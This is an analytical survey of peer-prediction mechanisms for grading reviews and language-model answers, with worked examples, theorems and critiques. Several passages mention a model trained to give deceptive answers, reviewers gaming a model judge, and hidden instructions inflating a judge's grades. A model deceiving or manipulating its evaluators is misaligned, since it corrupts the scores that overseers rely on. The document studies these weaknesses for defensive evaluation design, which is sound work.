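Xu and colleagues compare models' reviews with human ones. Qiu and colleagues instead have several models answer the same question and serve as each other's peers, with no humans involved. They adapt a mechanism that Schoenebeck and Yu (2023) designed for people in *Two Strongly Truthful Mechanisms for Three Heterogeneous Agents Answering One Question*. For example, suppose three friends have watched a political debate. One of them predicts who the second thinks won, once before and once after hearing the third's opinion.

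In Qiu and colleagues' Algorithm 1, the models whose answers are under evaluation are the participants, and a separate group of models, possibly much weaker, makes the predictions. Each round has three roles:

- The source is the participant whose answer the round evaluates.
- The target is the participant whose answer is to be predicted, so it plays the peer.
- The expert is the predictor. It gives a probability for the target's answer without seeing the source's answer, and another after seeing it.

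The algorithm runs through every combination of the three. With n participants and m predictors that makes n²m rounds per question. In each round it adds to the scores

source: ln Q(target's answer given source's answer) − ln Q(target's answer)

predictor: ln Q(target's answer given source's answer) + ln Q(target's answer).

The predictor gets the sum of its log scores because each one rewards an honest probability. If it got the difference, it could score higher by pretending to know very little at the start. The target gets no reward for the round, but each participant gives only one answer, which is also used when it is the source, so it can't save its effort for the rounds that are rewarded.

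As printed, the algorithm's loops also include rounds in which a participant is its own target. In those rounds the predictor has already seen the answer and can copy it, so the participant would receive a score of nearly −ln Q(its answer). For a long answer that is hundreds of nats, and it grows as the answer gets longer and more unusual. The proofs exclude these rounds, and implementations should too.

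### An example with two participants

Suppose both answers to a yes-or-no question are equally likely to be correct. Model A is right 90% of the time and model B 70%, independently of each other, and the single predictor's probabilities reflect this. The two models agree with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66.

Suppose A and B both say "yes". In the round with A as source, the predictor gives B's "yes" a probability of 0.5 before it sees A's answer and 0.66 afterwards. A earns ln(0.66/0.5) = 0.278, and the predictor earns ln 0.66 + ln 0.5 = −1.109. A and B then swap roles, with the same results. When they disagree, A and B each earn ln(0.34/0.5) = −0.386. Over many questions, A and B each average 0.052.

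If B always reports the opposite of what it believes, while the predictor still treats its answers as honest, agreement drops to 34% and B's average score falls to −0.160. This gives B a good reason to be honest, but A's average falls to −0.160 as well. The table adds a third model, C, which is right 80% of the time, and sums each model's scores over its pairings with the other two.

| | A and B, both honest | A and B, B lies | A, B and C, all honest | A, B and C, B lies |
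|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (right 90%) | 0.052 | −0.160 | 0.172 | −0.040 |
| B (right 70%) | 0.052 | −0.160 | 0.081 | −0.249 |
| C (right 80%) | | | 0.149 | 0.032 |

With two models, the scores always tie, regardless of which model is better or which one lies. Pointwise mutual information is symmetric, so A's answer raises the probability of B's by the same factor as B's raises the probability of A's. Schoenebeck and Yu use this symmetry to build a second mechanism that rewards the target instead of the source. With three models, the scores rank the models correctly if all are honest. If B lies, B comes last, but A also drops below C because the predictor gave A a higher probability of agreeing with B than it gave C.

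Qiu and colleagues offer the opposing intuition that a well-informed source can teach the predictor to imitate a less informed target, but not the reverse. In their talk they ask the audience how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls once around a circle of radius 3, and then what a random person in the room would answer. Somebody who knows that the answer is four can also see why many people will say three. This may describe how an actual language model behaves, but it can't describe a predictor whose forecasts all come from one joint distribution, since for such a predictor the two directions are equal.

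Qiu and colleagues' method often tells an honest model from a deceptive one with only two participants in their experiments. This must be because real predictors fall short of ideal ones, or because of the prompt. The prompt presents the participants as two students, Alice and Bob, and shows three earlier questions with both students' answers. When the predictor forecasts without the source, the prompt shows only the target's earlier answers, so a source's score also includes whatever its past answers reveal about the target.

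Xu and colleagues tested how symmetric a real predictor is by comparing Q(x) × Q(y given x) with Q(y) × Q(x given y), which would be equal for a consistent distribution. Across 5,328 pairs of reviews, the rank correlation between the two products was 0.943. But a high correlation was likely anyway, because long reviews have low probabilities in either order, and the pointwise mutual information could still differ substantially between the two directions.

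### Theorem 1: a shared prior

Theorem 1 assumes that all participants and predictors share one prior over the participants' private answers. Qiu and colleagues state that, under this assumption, it is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium for every participant to give its real answer and every predictor its real probabilities, and that no other equilibrium gives any agent a higher payoff.

Honest answering is an equilibrium because the log score is proper, as in Miller and colleagues' mechanism. Qiu and colleagues also claim that honesty gives the highest payoff, which isn't true in Miller and colleagues' mechanism, where two reviewers who always write "good" outscore honest ones. For this claim, Qiu and colleagues apply the data processing inequality twice, once to the source's answers and once to the target's. If A and B always say "yes" and the predictor knows it, the predictor gives "yes" a probability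 of one with or without the source, so both models score ln 1 − ln 1 = 0.

That depends on the predictor's probabilities reflecting the participants' strategies. A fixed language model that takes answers at face value would keep using 0.5 and 0.66, and two models that always said "yes" would score 0.278 each, about five times their score for honest answers. Even a perfect predictor can't make honesty the unique best outcome because, as Schoenebeck and Yu point out, a mechanism without access to the prior can't reward the truth more than a consistent relabelling, such as everyone swapping "yes" and "no".

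The proof also covers only the participants, although the theorem is stated for any agent. In the example, the predictor averages −1.33 per round when everyone is honest but earns zero if A and B always say "yes", so a predictor has an incentive to favor uninformative models. Schoenebeck and Yu avoid this problem for the total payment, though not for each agent's payment, by subtracting the predictor's initial log score from the source's payment three times instead of once. The payments in a round then add up to twice the improvement in the forecast, and honest reporting maximizes that total. Qiu and colleagues dropped the factor of three to get a more stable evaluation score. This does no harm in their experiments, because they never train the predictors, but it would matter if somebody trained predictors on their own payments.

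### Theorem 2: different priors

Models trained on different data won't share a prior. A participant that knows a predictor's mistaken beliefs can do better by tailoring its answer to them, as the reviewer did when the editor wrongly assumed an even split of good and bad papers. With many predictors and many targets, an answer tailored to one predictor's mistakes tends to score worse with the others. Qiu and colleagues use this idea in Theorem 2, their result for large pools with different priors.

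The theorem applies to a slight variant, Algorithm 2, which averages the predictors' probabilities before taking the logarithm. The theorem's formula includes I₀ and L₀, the two limits on how extreme beliefs can be. Qiu and colleagues give an example that meets both limits, a four-option multiple-choice question where nobody ever gives an option a probability below 1%. Each limit is then at most about 4.6. For an ε of 0.1 nats and a 5% chance of failure, the theorem requires about 7,600 participants and as many predictors. Running every round for a single question would take more than 400 billion forecasts.

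The number of models required may be even larger. The theorem's formula divides by ε, but the term in the proof that comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, divides by ε squared. When ε is small, dividing by ε squared requires far more models.

A more practical difficulty is that Theorem 2 assumes that participants and predictors come from the same population. The method is attractive because a small, weak predictor might keep strong models honest, but a model with 135 million parameters is hardly a random draw from the same population as one with 8 billion. The theorem is better read as a reason to use a varied pool than as a guarantee for any existing experiment.

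### From scores to training

Qiu and colleagues collect answers to each question from several participants, score them, and pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, without anyone having to say which answer is correct. They then train a model on these pairs with direct preference optimization, a common method that makes the higher-scoring answer more likely relative to the lower-scoring one. The answers are typically 300 to 1,000 words long, so the score reflects the reasoning much more than the final line.

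The method uses only which of the two answers scored higher, so a pair with nearly equal scores counts as much as one with a large gap. In Qiu and colleagues' experiment, training on 120,000 such pairs restored most of the accuracy that an 8-billion-parameter model had lost through training on deceptive answers. They scored the answers before training on the pairs began, so the model couldn't learn what the predictor rewards and exploit it over several rounds. Theorem 1 describes models that have already adapted to each other, a situation this experiment didn't create.

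*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a related method, Internal Coherence Maximization, which searches for a set of logically consistent labels that a single model can predict from one another. An assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet and trained this way, with no human labels, scored about as well on average as a version trained on human labels. The method uses mutual predictability without the incentive argument, since one model supplies every label and there is no separate peer.

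### What has to be independent

Xu and colleagues assume that the model's review and the peer's review are independent given the paper. Their proposition needs this assumption because noise could raise L's score if it were related to the peer's review. A model that had seen a conference's published reviews during training could write poor reviews that still predict the peers' reviews well. Xu and colleagues address this by using each year's new submissions and reviews.

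Qiu and colleagues don't assume that answers are independent given the question. The answers can have any joint distribution, as long as each participant knows only its own answer and any lie depends on that answer alone. This makes the theorem more general, but it also weakens what honesty means, since an honest answer is whatever the model believes. If two models learned the same misconception from the same training data, their answers will predict each other well when both state it.

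*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* departs further from independence than either. Its models answer one after another, and each answer's score depends on how much it helps predict a final answer that combines them. An early answer may score well because it was right or because it influenced the final one.

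## Asking only whether two texts are about the same thing

GPPM, GEM and the scores of Qiu and colleagues all depend on the probability that a language model gives to a long piece of text. In *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, Zachary Robertson and Sanmi Koyejo argue that this makes the scores fragile, because not every provider supplies the probabilities, and rewriting the reviews before scoring them makes it harder to prove anything about a reviewer who tries to cheat. They think a model is more reliable when it only has to classify whether two texts come from the same source.

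The experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, on ten tasks that covered translation, summaries and peer reviews. On all ten, the model separated careful texts from lazy or distorted ones better when asked whether two texts had the same source than when asked which of two texts was better without seeing the original document.

### The same-source test

The test estimates a kind of mutual information based on total variation, which measures how far apart two distributions are. One distribution describes two reviews of the same paper, and the other describes reviews of two separate papers. The total variation mutual information is

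½ × the sum over all x and y of | P(x, y) − P(x) P(y) |.

The total variation is zero when the reports are independent and never exceeds one. For the earlier example of two reviewers who are each right 80% of the time, each of the two ways to agree has a probability of 0.34 on the same paper and 0.25 on different papers. Each of the two ways to disagree has a probability of 0.16 on the same paper and 0.25 on different papers. All four differences are 0.09, and the total variation is half their sum, 0.18. Honest reviewers also averaged 0.18 under Correlated Agreement.

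Nobody can add up these differences over all possible written reviews, but total variation has a second definition that avoids the sum. Suppose that a critic, which is Robertson and Koyejo's role for the language model, sees pairs of reviews and labels each pair "same paper" or "different papers". The true positive rate is the share of same-paper pairs that it labels correctly, and the true negative rate is the share of different-paper pairs that it labels correctly. The critic's score is

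true positive rate + true negative rate − 1.

Total variation is the highest average score any labelling rule can reach, so an actual critic's average score gives a lower bound on it. The best rule is to answer "same" whenever a pair is more likely to come from one paper than from two. For Shannon's mutual information, the best rule would also have to specify how much more likely. Robertson (2025) points out in *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation* that, apart from rescaling, total variation is the only measure in its family for which a yes or no is the best answer. An editor estimating it therefore loses nothing by asking a yes-or-no question.

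In Robertson and Koyejo's experiments, the critic's prompt contains the two texts and a one-line description of the task, but not the paper being reviewed. It tells the critic to look for shared details, similar topics and overlap that would be unlikely if the sources differed. The critic can reason before it answers, but only its final choice counts. The prompt offers three choices (significant gain, little gain or no gain in information), although the theory needs only two.

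Suppose an editor pairs each reviewer's reviews with 100 reviews of the same papers and 100 reviews of other papers, and gets these invented results:

| Reviewer | Same-paper pairs labelled "same" | Different-paper pairs labelled "different" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes specific reviews | 90% | 80% | 0.7 |
| Writes vaguer reviews | 60% | 80% | 0.4 |
| Submits one text for every paper | 30% | 70% | 0 |

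The third reviewer scores zero because their text never changes, so the critic can't do better than chance. A critic that always outputs "same" would also give every reviewer zero, since it gets every same-paper pair right and every different-paper pair wrong. With 100 pairs of each kind, the first reviewer's score of 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.05.

The data processing inequality holds for total variation too, so distorting a report can't raise its total variation with the peer's. Robertson and Koyejo also pay whoever runs the critic the sum of the reviewers' scores. No labelling rule can score above the true total variation on average, so this person earns the most by finding the most accurate rule. In Qiu and colleagues' algorithm, by contrast, a predictor earned more when the participants were uninformative.

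But the inequality limits only the best rule's score. A fixed critic usually scores below the best rule, and a reviewer can then gain by making her reviews easier for that critic to match, as happened when Robertson and Koyejo changed the surface form of their texts.

The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of reviewers, so thirty reviewers need 870 comparisons per paper if each ordered pair gets one. Robertson found that a reviewer's score on an item is roughly her ability minus the item's difficulty, which lets an editor fill in missing scores. Using a third of the scores on a set of medical summaries, this method ranked 30 ways of writing a summary, and its ranking had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the ranking from the full data.

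### What a sample can certify

Robertson and Koyejo's theoretical case against Shannon's mutual information is their Theorem 3.3. It extends a result in McAllester and Stratos's *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) from Shannon's measure to a family of measures that includes total variation.

Suppose an editor has N pairs of reports and wants a lower bound on the true mutual information with 95% confidence. The editor makes no assumptions about how people write reviews, so the bound must hold for every possible distribution. The theorem covers procedures that ignore the content of the reports and only count how often each distinct pair occurred.

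From the true distribution, the proof constructs a second one that the editor can't tell apart from it. The proof ranks all possible pairs of reports from most to least common and fixes a whole number k, which controls how often the argument may fail. The second distribution gives the first k × N² pairs their true probabilities, spreads the remaining probability evenly over the next k × N² pairs, and gives every later pair zero. At most 2kN² pairs are therefore possible under the second distribution, however many were possible under the true one.

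The editor's counts can reveal the difference only if one of the pairs beyond the first kN² turns up twice. Each of these rare pairs has a probability of at most 1/(kN²). A sample of N has N(N − 1)/2 ways to pick two draws, so the probability of a repeat is at most 1/(2k) under either distribution. Without a repeat, the editor sees some common pairs and a number of rare ones that occur once each, which looks the same in both cases. (This also requires that no report appears in two different rare pairs, which is a safe assumption for long reviews.)

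The editor's number has to be safe for the impostor as well, so with probability at least 1 − δ − 1/k it is no higher than the most information that 2kN² possible pairs can carry. Here δ is the chance of error that the editor accepts. The limit is ln(2kN²) for Shannon's measure and 1 − 1/(2kN²) for total variation.

With N = 100 and k = 10, there are 2 × 10 × 100² = 200,000 possible pairs. The ceiling is 12.2 nats for Shannon information and 0.999995 for total variation, which can't exceed one. With δ = 5%, these ceilings hold with probability at least 85%.

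Raising the Shannon ceiling by one nat takes about 1.65 times as many pairs. GPT-4o's reviews averaged 20.1 nats under GEM with the larger predictor and 48.0 with the smaller one. With k = 10, an editor who made no assumptions would need about 5,200 pairs to certify 20.1 nats and nearly six billion to certify 48.0.

### How much the theorem proves about real reviews

The theorem limits what an editor can certify. It doesn't show that the same-source test will come near the ceiling for total variation, because that depends on how good the critic is. An editor's confidence in the test comes from ordinary averaging. If the critic and its prompt stay fixed, the error in estimating its two rates shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of pairs, whatever the distribution of reviews.

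This advantage comes from asking for a yes or no as much as from using total variation. In the example, the critic says "same" for 90% of same-paper pairs and 20% of different-paper pairs. From those two rates the editor can also calculate a lower bound on the Shannon information between the reviews:

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8) = 1.15 nats.

Robertson and Koyejo mention this calculation and warn that it describes the critic's labels instead of the texts, because reducing each pair of texts to a label hides the huge variety that makes the worst case so bad. The warning also applies to their own score, which they calculate from the same labels.

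The theorem also doesn't settle whether text probabilities work badly on real reviews. Its editor knows nothing about language, whereas the predictor in GPPM or GEM was trained on an enormous amount of writing. GPPM's guarantee assumes that this predictor is accurate to within ε. The theorem's setting excludes assumptions of this kind, so although the assumption may be false, the theorem gives no reason to think so.

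McAllester and Stratos drew a milder conclusion from their version, that estimators without formal guarantees might still be useful. They proposed calculating mutual information as the difference between two entropies, each estimated with a trained model, and reported that this can measure large amounts of information from a sample of feasible size. GEM computes its score as the same difference.

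An editor who only wants to pay the better reviewer more also doesn't need a certified number of nats. The theorem matters most when the score itself has to be a valid measurement, for example in an audit of a system whose outputs might come from any distribution.

### A careful review and a shallow one can score the same

Two reviews can clearly be about the same paper even if neither is good. Once the critic identifies the shared paper with certainty, nothing else in a review can raise the score.

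Suppose a conference's papers fall evenly into 100 topics, and a paper's topic is unrelated to its quality. A complete review names the topic and gives a verdict that is right 80% of the time. Two reviews of the same paper always name the same topic, while reviews of two different papers do so 1% of the time. The best critic ignores the verdicts, because even pairs of reviews that name the same topic but disagree about quality are 64 times as common among reviews of the same paper as among reviews of different papers. The table compares three kinds of review, each scored against a complete review by a peer.

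| The review contains | Total variation | Shannon information |
|---|---|---|
| Topic and verdict | 0.99 | 4.67 nats |
| Topic only | 0.99 | 4.61 nats |
| Verdict only | 0.18 | 0.07 nats |

Under Shannon's measure, the verdict always adds 0.066 nats, as in the original example. Under total variation, it adds 0.18 if the review contains nothing else and zero if the review also names the topic, so a reviewer who can identify the topic from the title has no reason to read further.

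Correlated Agreement has the same weakness for the same reason. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016), by Victor Shnayder and colleagues, introduced the mechanism and showed that honest reporting scores at least as well as any other strategy, and strictly better than any strategy that ignores what the reviewer saw. But honesty may only tie with a strategy that merges several signals into one. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) gives a condition that rules out such ties. It uses a table with one reviewer's possible reports as rows and the other's as columns, where each cell records whether that pair of reports is more common on the same item than by chance. Honesty is strictly best if no two rows and no two columns are identical. In the example, the rows for "topic 7, good" and "topic 7, bad" are identical, so a reviewer can drop the verdict without lowering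 their score.

*An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016), by Yuqing Kong and Grant Schoenebeck, gives a more general condition. Each measure in the family uses its own function of the ratio between P(x, y) and P(x) P(y), and the strict guarantee needs that function to curve everywhere, as Shannon's does. The function for total variation is two straight lines that meet at a ratio of one. Ratios of 64 and 136 (the value when the two verdicts agree) lie on the same line, so they count as the same kind of evidence.

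Robertson and Koyejo's own data contain the effect. They had GPT-4o-mini review 100 papers submitted to ICLR in 2023, following a range of instructions, and included the real human reviews for comparison. These are the average same-source scores for some of the groups:

| Reviews of ICLR papers | Average score |
|---|---|
| Faithful reviews by the model | 0.901 |
| Low-effort reviews by the model | 0.894 |
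| Reviews that subtly alter the paper's results | 0.893 |
| Reviews by human reviewers | 0.818 |
| Reviews that misdescribe the paper's method | 0.758 |

For the low-effort reviews, the model had to take notes of at most two or three sentences per section and then write the review from those notes alone. This lowered the score by 0.007 points. Altering the results lowered it by a similarly small amount, since a review with a wrong number is still plainly about the same paper. The test did detect reviews that described a different method, probably because they looked like reviews of another paper. The human reviews scored lower than the low-effort machine reviews. One likely reason is that a single model wrote all the machine reviews to a fixed template, so they resembled each other more.

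Robertson found that only 2–3% of scores across summaries, translations and reviews were exactly at the limit of +1 or −1. But reviews of very different depth get scores in a narrow band below the limit, and his ranking was much weaker on the ICLR reviews than on summaries.

An editor could make the test harder by drawing the different-paper pairs from papers on the same topic. In the example with 100 topics, a review that only named the topic would then score 0, and a review with a verdict would score 0.18. The synopsis in GSPPM serves the same purpose. The editor would need enough similar papers, though. With 100 pairs of each kind, the standard error on the 0.18 would be about 0.07. Robertson and Koyejo suggest richer critics, calibration for each field and extra quality controls, and recommend using their score alongside other judgments instead of ranking reviewers by it alone.

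### Running one model again instead of finding a peer

Every method so far needs a second reviewer, whose own mistakes limit the score. This peer can reveal the first reviewer's knowledge of the paper only as far as the peer shares it. *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (Robertson, September 2026) proposes dropping the peer when the reviewer is a model that the editor can run as often as needed.

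The editor has the model review one paper and keeps that review as the anchor. The editor then reruns the model on the same paper until a review matches the anchor, and separately runs it on one newly drawn paper after another until a review matches. If the model's reviews are specific to each paper, a match will take few runs on the same paper and many on others. If it writes the same review for every paper, both matches will take equally few runs.

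Robertson turns the two waits into a payment. If the first match comes at run s on the same paper and at run f on fresh papers, the payment is

(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(f − 1)) − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(s − 1)),

where a sum is zero if the match comes on the first run. Suppose the anchor is "good". On the same paper, the model says "good" at once, and on fresh papers it says "bad", "bad", "good". Then s is 1 and f is 3, and the payment is 1 + 1/2 = 1.5. If the same-paper match had taken four runs and the fresh match one, the payment would be −(1 + 1/2 + 1/3), or −1.83.

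If an event has probability p on each try and first happens on try n, then 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1) averages exactly −ln p. The difference between the two sums therefore averages the log probability of the anchor answer on this paper minus its log probability on a random paper. Averaged over papers and answers, this difference is the Shannon mutual information between the paper and the model's answer. The limit on payments from a fixed number of samples doesn't apply here, because the number of runs varies.

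In a second version, the editor pays for a related quantity, Pearson information, which averages the ratio of the two probabilities instead of its logarithm and subtracts one. The editor runs the model once more on the same paper and pays −1 if the answer doesn't match the anchor. If it does match, the editor runs the model on fresh papers until an answer matches the anchor, and pays f − 1, where f is the number of fresh papers used.

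Robertson's main example shows why reruns shouldn't simply stand in for peers. Half of all papers are good, and each run of the model has an independent 10% chance of getting a paper's quality wrong. One run carries 0.368 nats of information about the paper's quality. Two runs on the same paper disagree 18% of the time, when exactly one of them is wrong, so one run carries only 0.222 nats about the other. An editor who scored the model against its own rerun would therefore count the random errors twice. The waiting-time payment averages the full 0.368. Its expected value is ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.588 when the anchor is right and ln(0.1/0.5) = −1.609 when it is wrong.

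This takes five runs on average, including the anchor, and the Pearson version takes 3.64. Individual payments vary a lot, with a standard deviation in the example of about 1.1 nats, three times the average. An editor would therefore need about 900 rounds, or about 4,600 runs, to estimate the average payment with a standard error of a tenth of its value.

Written reviews require far more runs. The same review hardly ever appears twice, so the editor needs a looser definition of a match. Robertson requires the matching rule to sort all possible reviews into separate categories, and pays zero if it doesn't. The same-source critic would often fail this condition, since it may match review A with B and B with C, but not A with C. The editor would have to give each review a label from a fixed list and compare labels. With 1,000 equally common labels, one payment takes between 1,000 and about 2,000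 runs on average, and it can't reward more than ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. Reviewers earn nothing for information in their reviews that the labels leave out.

### Why this doesn't work for people

The calculation requires the runs to be independent, but people remember their earlier answers. A reviewer who sees the same paper twice will repeat her first verdict, so the same-paper wait is always one run. If she is wrong 10% of the time, she would average 0.693 nats, as much as a perfect judge, instead of the 0.368 that independent runs would give. She can also raise her payment by deliberately avoiding her first answer on the fresh papers, which lengthens the wait there. Aznag and colleagues found the same problem with their own variable-length payment.

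A model that starts each run from the same state, with no record of the others, can't do either. Robertson treats this as a real restriction, because the guarantee no longer holds if the model adapts to its history or to the time elapsed, so it would not cover an AI agent that keeps notes between tasks. The model must also choose one way of reporting before the runs begin. Under these conditions, Robertson proved that honest reporting, together with the best matching rule, gives the highest average payment and is a Nash equilibrium. Robertson checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step.

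The payment measures how much the model's answers depend on the paper, not whether they are right. The score in the example is 0.368 only because the model errs at random. If it misjudged the same 10% of papers on every run, all its reruns would match and it would average 0.693 nats, the same as a perfect judge. A model that always reported the opposite of what it found would also get 0.693.

Robertson compares two ways of choosing a matching rule in an example where two reviewers both perceive a paper's quality perfectly, but one reverses all her reports. If the editor keeps the rule that rewards agreement, the payoff falls from 1.25 to 0.75. If the editor picks the best rule again after seeing the reversed reports, the payoff stays at 1.25, because a reversed report is as informative as an honest one. Miller and colleagues' original mechanism fixes the meaning of each report in advance,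 so it penalises the reversal. The replication payment can't detect the reversal because it compares the model's reports only with each other.

It also doesn't matter which fact about the paper the model's review is based on. A model that wrote "good" whenever the title had an even number of letters, and "bad" otherwise, would score 0.693 nats if half of all titles had an even number. Comparing its reviews with those of a peer who had read the papers would reveal the problem. Her verdicts don't depend on the length of the title, so the mutual information between the two sets of reviews would be zero.

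## Scoring against a model judge or a trusted answer instead

An editor could score reviews without peers by asking a language model to grade each one, or by comparing them with an answer from someone the editor trusts.

### A judge with a rubric

A model judge reads a review and a list of criteria and returns a grade. This costs one model call per review and works when a paper has only one reviewer. Xu and colleagues used such a judge, GPT-4o, as the main rival to GEM. Its four criteria came from Review Quality Indicators, a scheme for rating reviews that predates language models. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) uses nearly the same list, plus conciseness, and its prompt gives an idea of what each criterion means:

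- Understanding: the comments are detailed and specific to the paper.
- Coverage: the review discusses soundness, presentation and contribution, with strengths and weaknesses.
- Substantiation: the review supports its evaluations.
- Constructiveness: the authors get useful feedback, politely put.

GPT-4's review of the 2020 ICLR submission would probably do well on coverage and constructiveness. The human reviewer does better on substantiation, having named the known result that the paper resembles. An editor who cares most about substantiation can give it more weight, which is harder to do with a score in nats.

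Judges will probably improve with each generation of models, because many of their mistakes come from not understanding the paper, and newer models understand more. Checking an objection is also easier than thinking of it. A judge might never notice that a paper repeats a textbook exercise, but could confirm it once a reviewer has named the exercise. A peer-based score can't reward that objection if the peer's review contains nothing related to it, however good the predictor is.

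Xu and colleagues found some support for this in their 2026 comparison of scoring methods. They damaged texts in various ways, such as deleting every other sentence, and checked whether each judge's average score fell significantly. GPT-4o-mini, released in 2024, failed 10 of the 37 tests, while three judges from 2025 failed four or five each. These judges had a reference text to compare with, so the result may not carry over to a judge that sees only the paper and the review. The newer judges were still open to manipulation in most tests.

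Different judges can also agree closely. In *EGTR-Review* (2026), three judge models scored machine-written reviews with an intraclass correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean identical scores. To reduce favouritism, the judges came from different model families than the model that produced most of the reviews. Because judges can also agree when they share a preference, the study added a human evaluation.

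The main weakness of a model judge is that nobody has proved that an honest, careful review gets the best grade. When Xu and colleagues replaced human reviews with ones Claude 3 Sonnet wrote from the abstract alone, GPT-4o's grades rose by 0.7 standard deviations. A reviewer who knows this has little reason to read the whole paper.

### Turning a trusted review into questions

Wu and Hartline (2024), in *ElicitationGPT*, give the language model a smaller job. Their data come from three university courses in which students reviewed each other's homework. An instructor reviewed the same homework, and the instructor's review serves as the truth. The model never decides how good a student's review is. It only summarizes texts and answers questions about what they contain, in five steps:

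1. The model reads the instructor's reviews of several submissions to the same assignment and extracts a list of points, such as "the base case is correct".
2. For each instructor review, the model records whether the instructor agrees or disagrees with each point. Silence counts as agreement, because an instructor who saw a mistake would probably have mentioned it.
3. The share of submissions on which the instructor agrees becomes the prior for that point.
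4. The model reads the student's review and records "agree", "disagree" or "not mentioned" for each point.
5. A proper scoring rule compares these answers with the instructor's answers for the same submission.

Students who solve the same problem tend to make the same few mistakes, so counting gives a usable prior here, unlike with reviews of research papers.

The scoring rule is V-shaped. It pays most for a correct answer that the prior made unlikely, and a fixed 0.5 for saying nothing. Suppose the base case is correct in 80% of submissions. The scores are then:

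| The student's review | The base case is correct | The base case is wrong | Average without looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls it correct | 0.625 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Calls it wrong | 0.375 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Doesn't mention it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A student who checks the base case and reports what she found averages 0.8 × 0.625 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.7. (Wu and Hartline's printed formula for this case swaps the two scores for wrong answers. With the swap, always writing "correct" would average 0.575, so the rule would no longer be proper.)

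Wu and Hartline prove two guarantees. The first is that a student does best by writing what she knows, assuming that the model reads every text perfectly and that she either knows the truth about a point or knows only how common it is. The second is that a student who hasn't looked at the homework can't average more than the 0.5 she would get by saying nothing, however well or badly the model reads. Whatever tricks her text contains, the model turns it into some fixed list of answers, and no fixed answer averages more than 0.5. So she gains nothing by hiding an instruction to the model in her review, although Wu and Hartline could raise a direct judge's grades that way.

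The assumption that students either know or don't know matters because a student who is only partly sure can gain by misreporting. Suppose a student thinks the base case is 60% likely to be correct. Her expected score is 0.375 if she writes "correct" and 0.625 if she writes "wrong", because her belief is below the 80% prior. She therefore does best by writing "wrong", even though she thinks the base case is probably correct. Wu and Hartline argue that this rarely comes up in homework reviews, where students back up their points with evidence from the submission. It would come up often in reviews of research.

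They also had to decide how to combine the points. Comments on clarity or length take little effort, so in one version they scored only the two topics with the most separate points, reasoning that a topic with many points takes more work to assess. This version gave the most consistent results. The table shows rank correlations between students' average scores over the term and two other measures.

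| Course | Students | ElicitationGPT and instructor's scores for reviews | ElicitationGPT and overall course grades | Instructor's scores and overall course grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms 1 | 23 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Algorithms 2 | 24 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| Mechanism design | 12 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.47 |

Wu and Hartline conclude that ElicitationGPT is less noisy than the instructor. The result is a little more impressive than it looks, because the course grades include the peer-grading scores, which should have favoured the instructor. But with 12 to 24 students, each correlation is uncertain by roughly 0.2 or more, and this version was the best of four. The other three had correlations of 0.32 to 0.69 with the instructor's scores. Grades given directly by GPT-4 followed the instructor's more closely in the two algorithms courses and less closely in mechanism design, perhaps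 because GPT-4 knew less about that subject.

Better models help this method too. With GPT-3.5 in place of GPT-4, the correlations with the instructor in the two algorithms courses fell to 0.18 and 0.11. Wu and Hartline attribute the drop to the summaries, in which the points were sorted badly into topics.

### Fitting the rule to the instructor's taste

A proper rule can still weigh points differently from the instructor. In *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) fit the weights to the instructor's grades. Each point has six possible scores, one for each combination of the student's three possible answers and the two possible truths. Among the scores that keep the rule proper, they choose those that bring each review's total closest to the instructor's grade. Points that hardly affect the grade, such as whether the submission is well structured, end up with scores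 that barely depend on what the student wrote.

On individual reviews, the fitted rule had a correlation of 0.72 with the instructor's grades, compared with 0.29 for a plain average over the points. The rule can also be fitted to a model judge's grades, where the correlation was 0.71. An editor could therefore use a judge's opinion of what makes a good review without giving students the incentives that come from being scored by the judge directly.

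These correlations probably overstate how well the rule would grade new reviews. The prompt asks for 10 to 12 points per assignment, which gives 60 to 72 scores to fit, but an assignment has only about 23 reviews. Lu, Wu and colleagues describe no separate reviews for testing. Overfitting would make grades less accurate, but it wouldn't give reviewers a reason to lie, because the fitted rule is still constrained to be proper. Their 2026 work with Xu leaves open how to fit the rule this way without a trusted text.

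### Checking only some of the reviews

The instructors in Wu and Hartline's data wrote one review for every three or four student reviews. An editor can save effort by checking a random sample, if reviewers don't know which reviews will be in it. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) shows that using peer prediction for the unchecked reviews can require more checks than giving their reviewers a fixed payment.

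The trouble comes from features that students can see at a glance and agree about almost perfectly, such as an essay's length or the number of spelling mistakes. Suppose half of all essays are good and half are long, and length is unrelated to quality. Students and teaching assistants each judge quality correctly 80% of the time, and a careful reading costs a student the equivalent of $9. The instructor scores checked essays by Correlated Agreement, which subtracts agreement on a penalty question from agreement on a bonus question, with a teaching assistant as the peer and $200 per point. Honest readers average 0.18 × $200 = $36 on a checked essay, while students who report the length instead average zero.

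If unchecked essays earn a fixed amount, reading is worthwhile once the chance of a check times $36 exceeds $9, so the instructor has to check more than a quarter of the essays. This works whatever the other students do, because no student's pay depends on the others.

The instructor could score the unchecked essays against other students' reports by the same rule. If everyone reads, each student earns $36 per essay, checked or not, and keeps $27. If everyone reports the length, their reports always agree on the same essay and agree half the time on different ones, so an unchecked essay earns $100. With a quarter of the essays checked, reporting the length averages $75 per essay. The instructor must check at least 73% of the essays before the group does better by reading.

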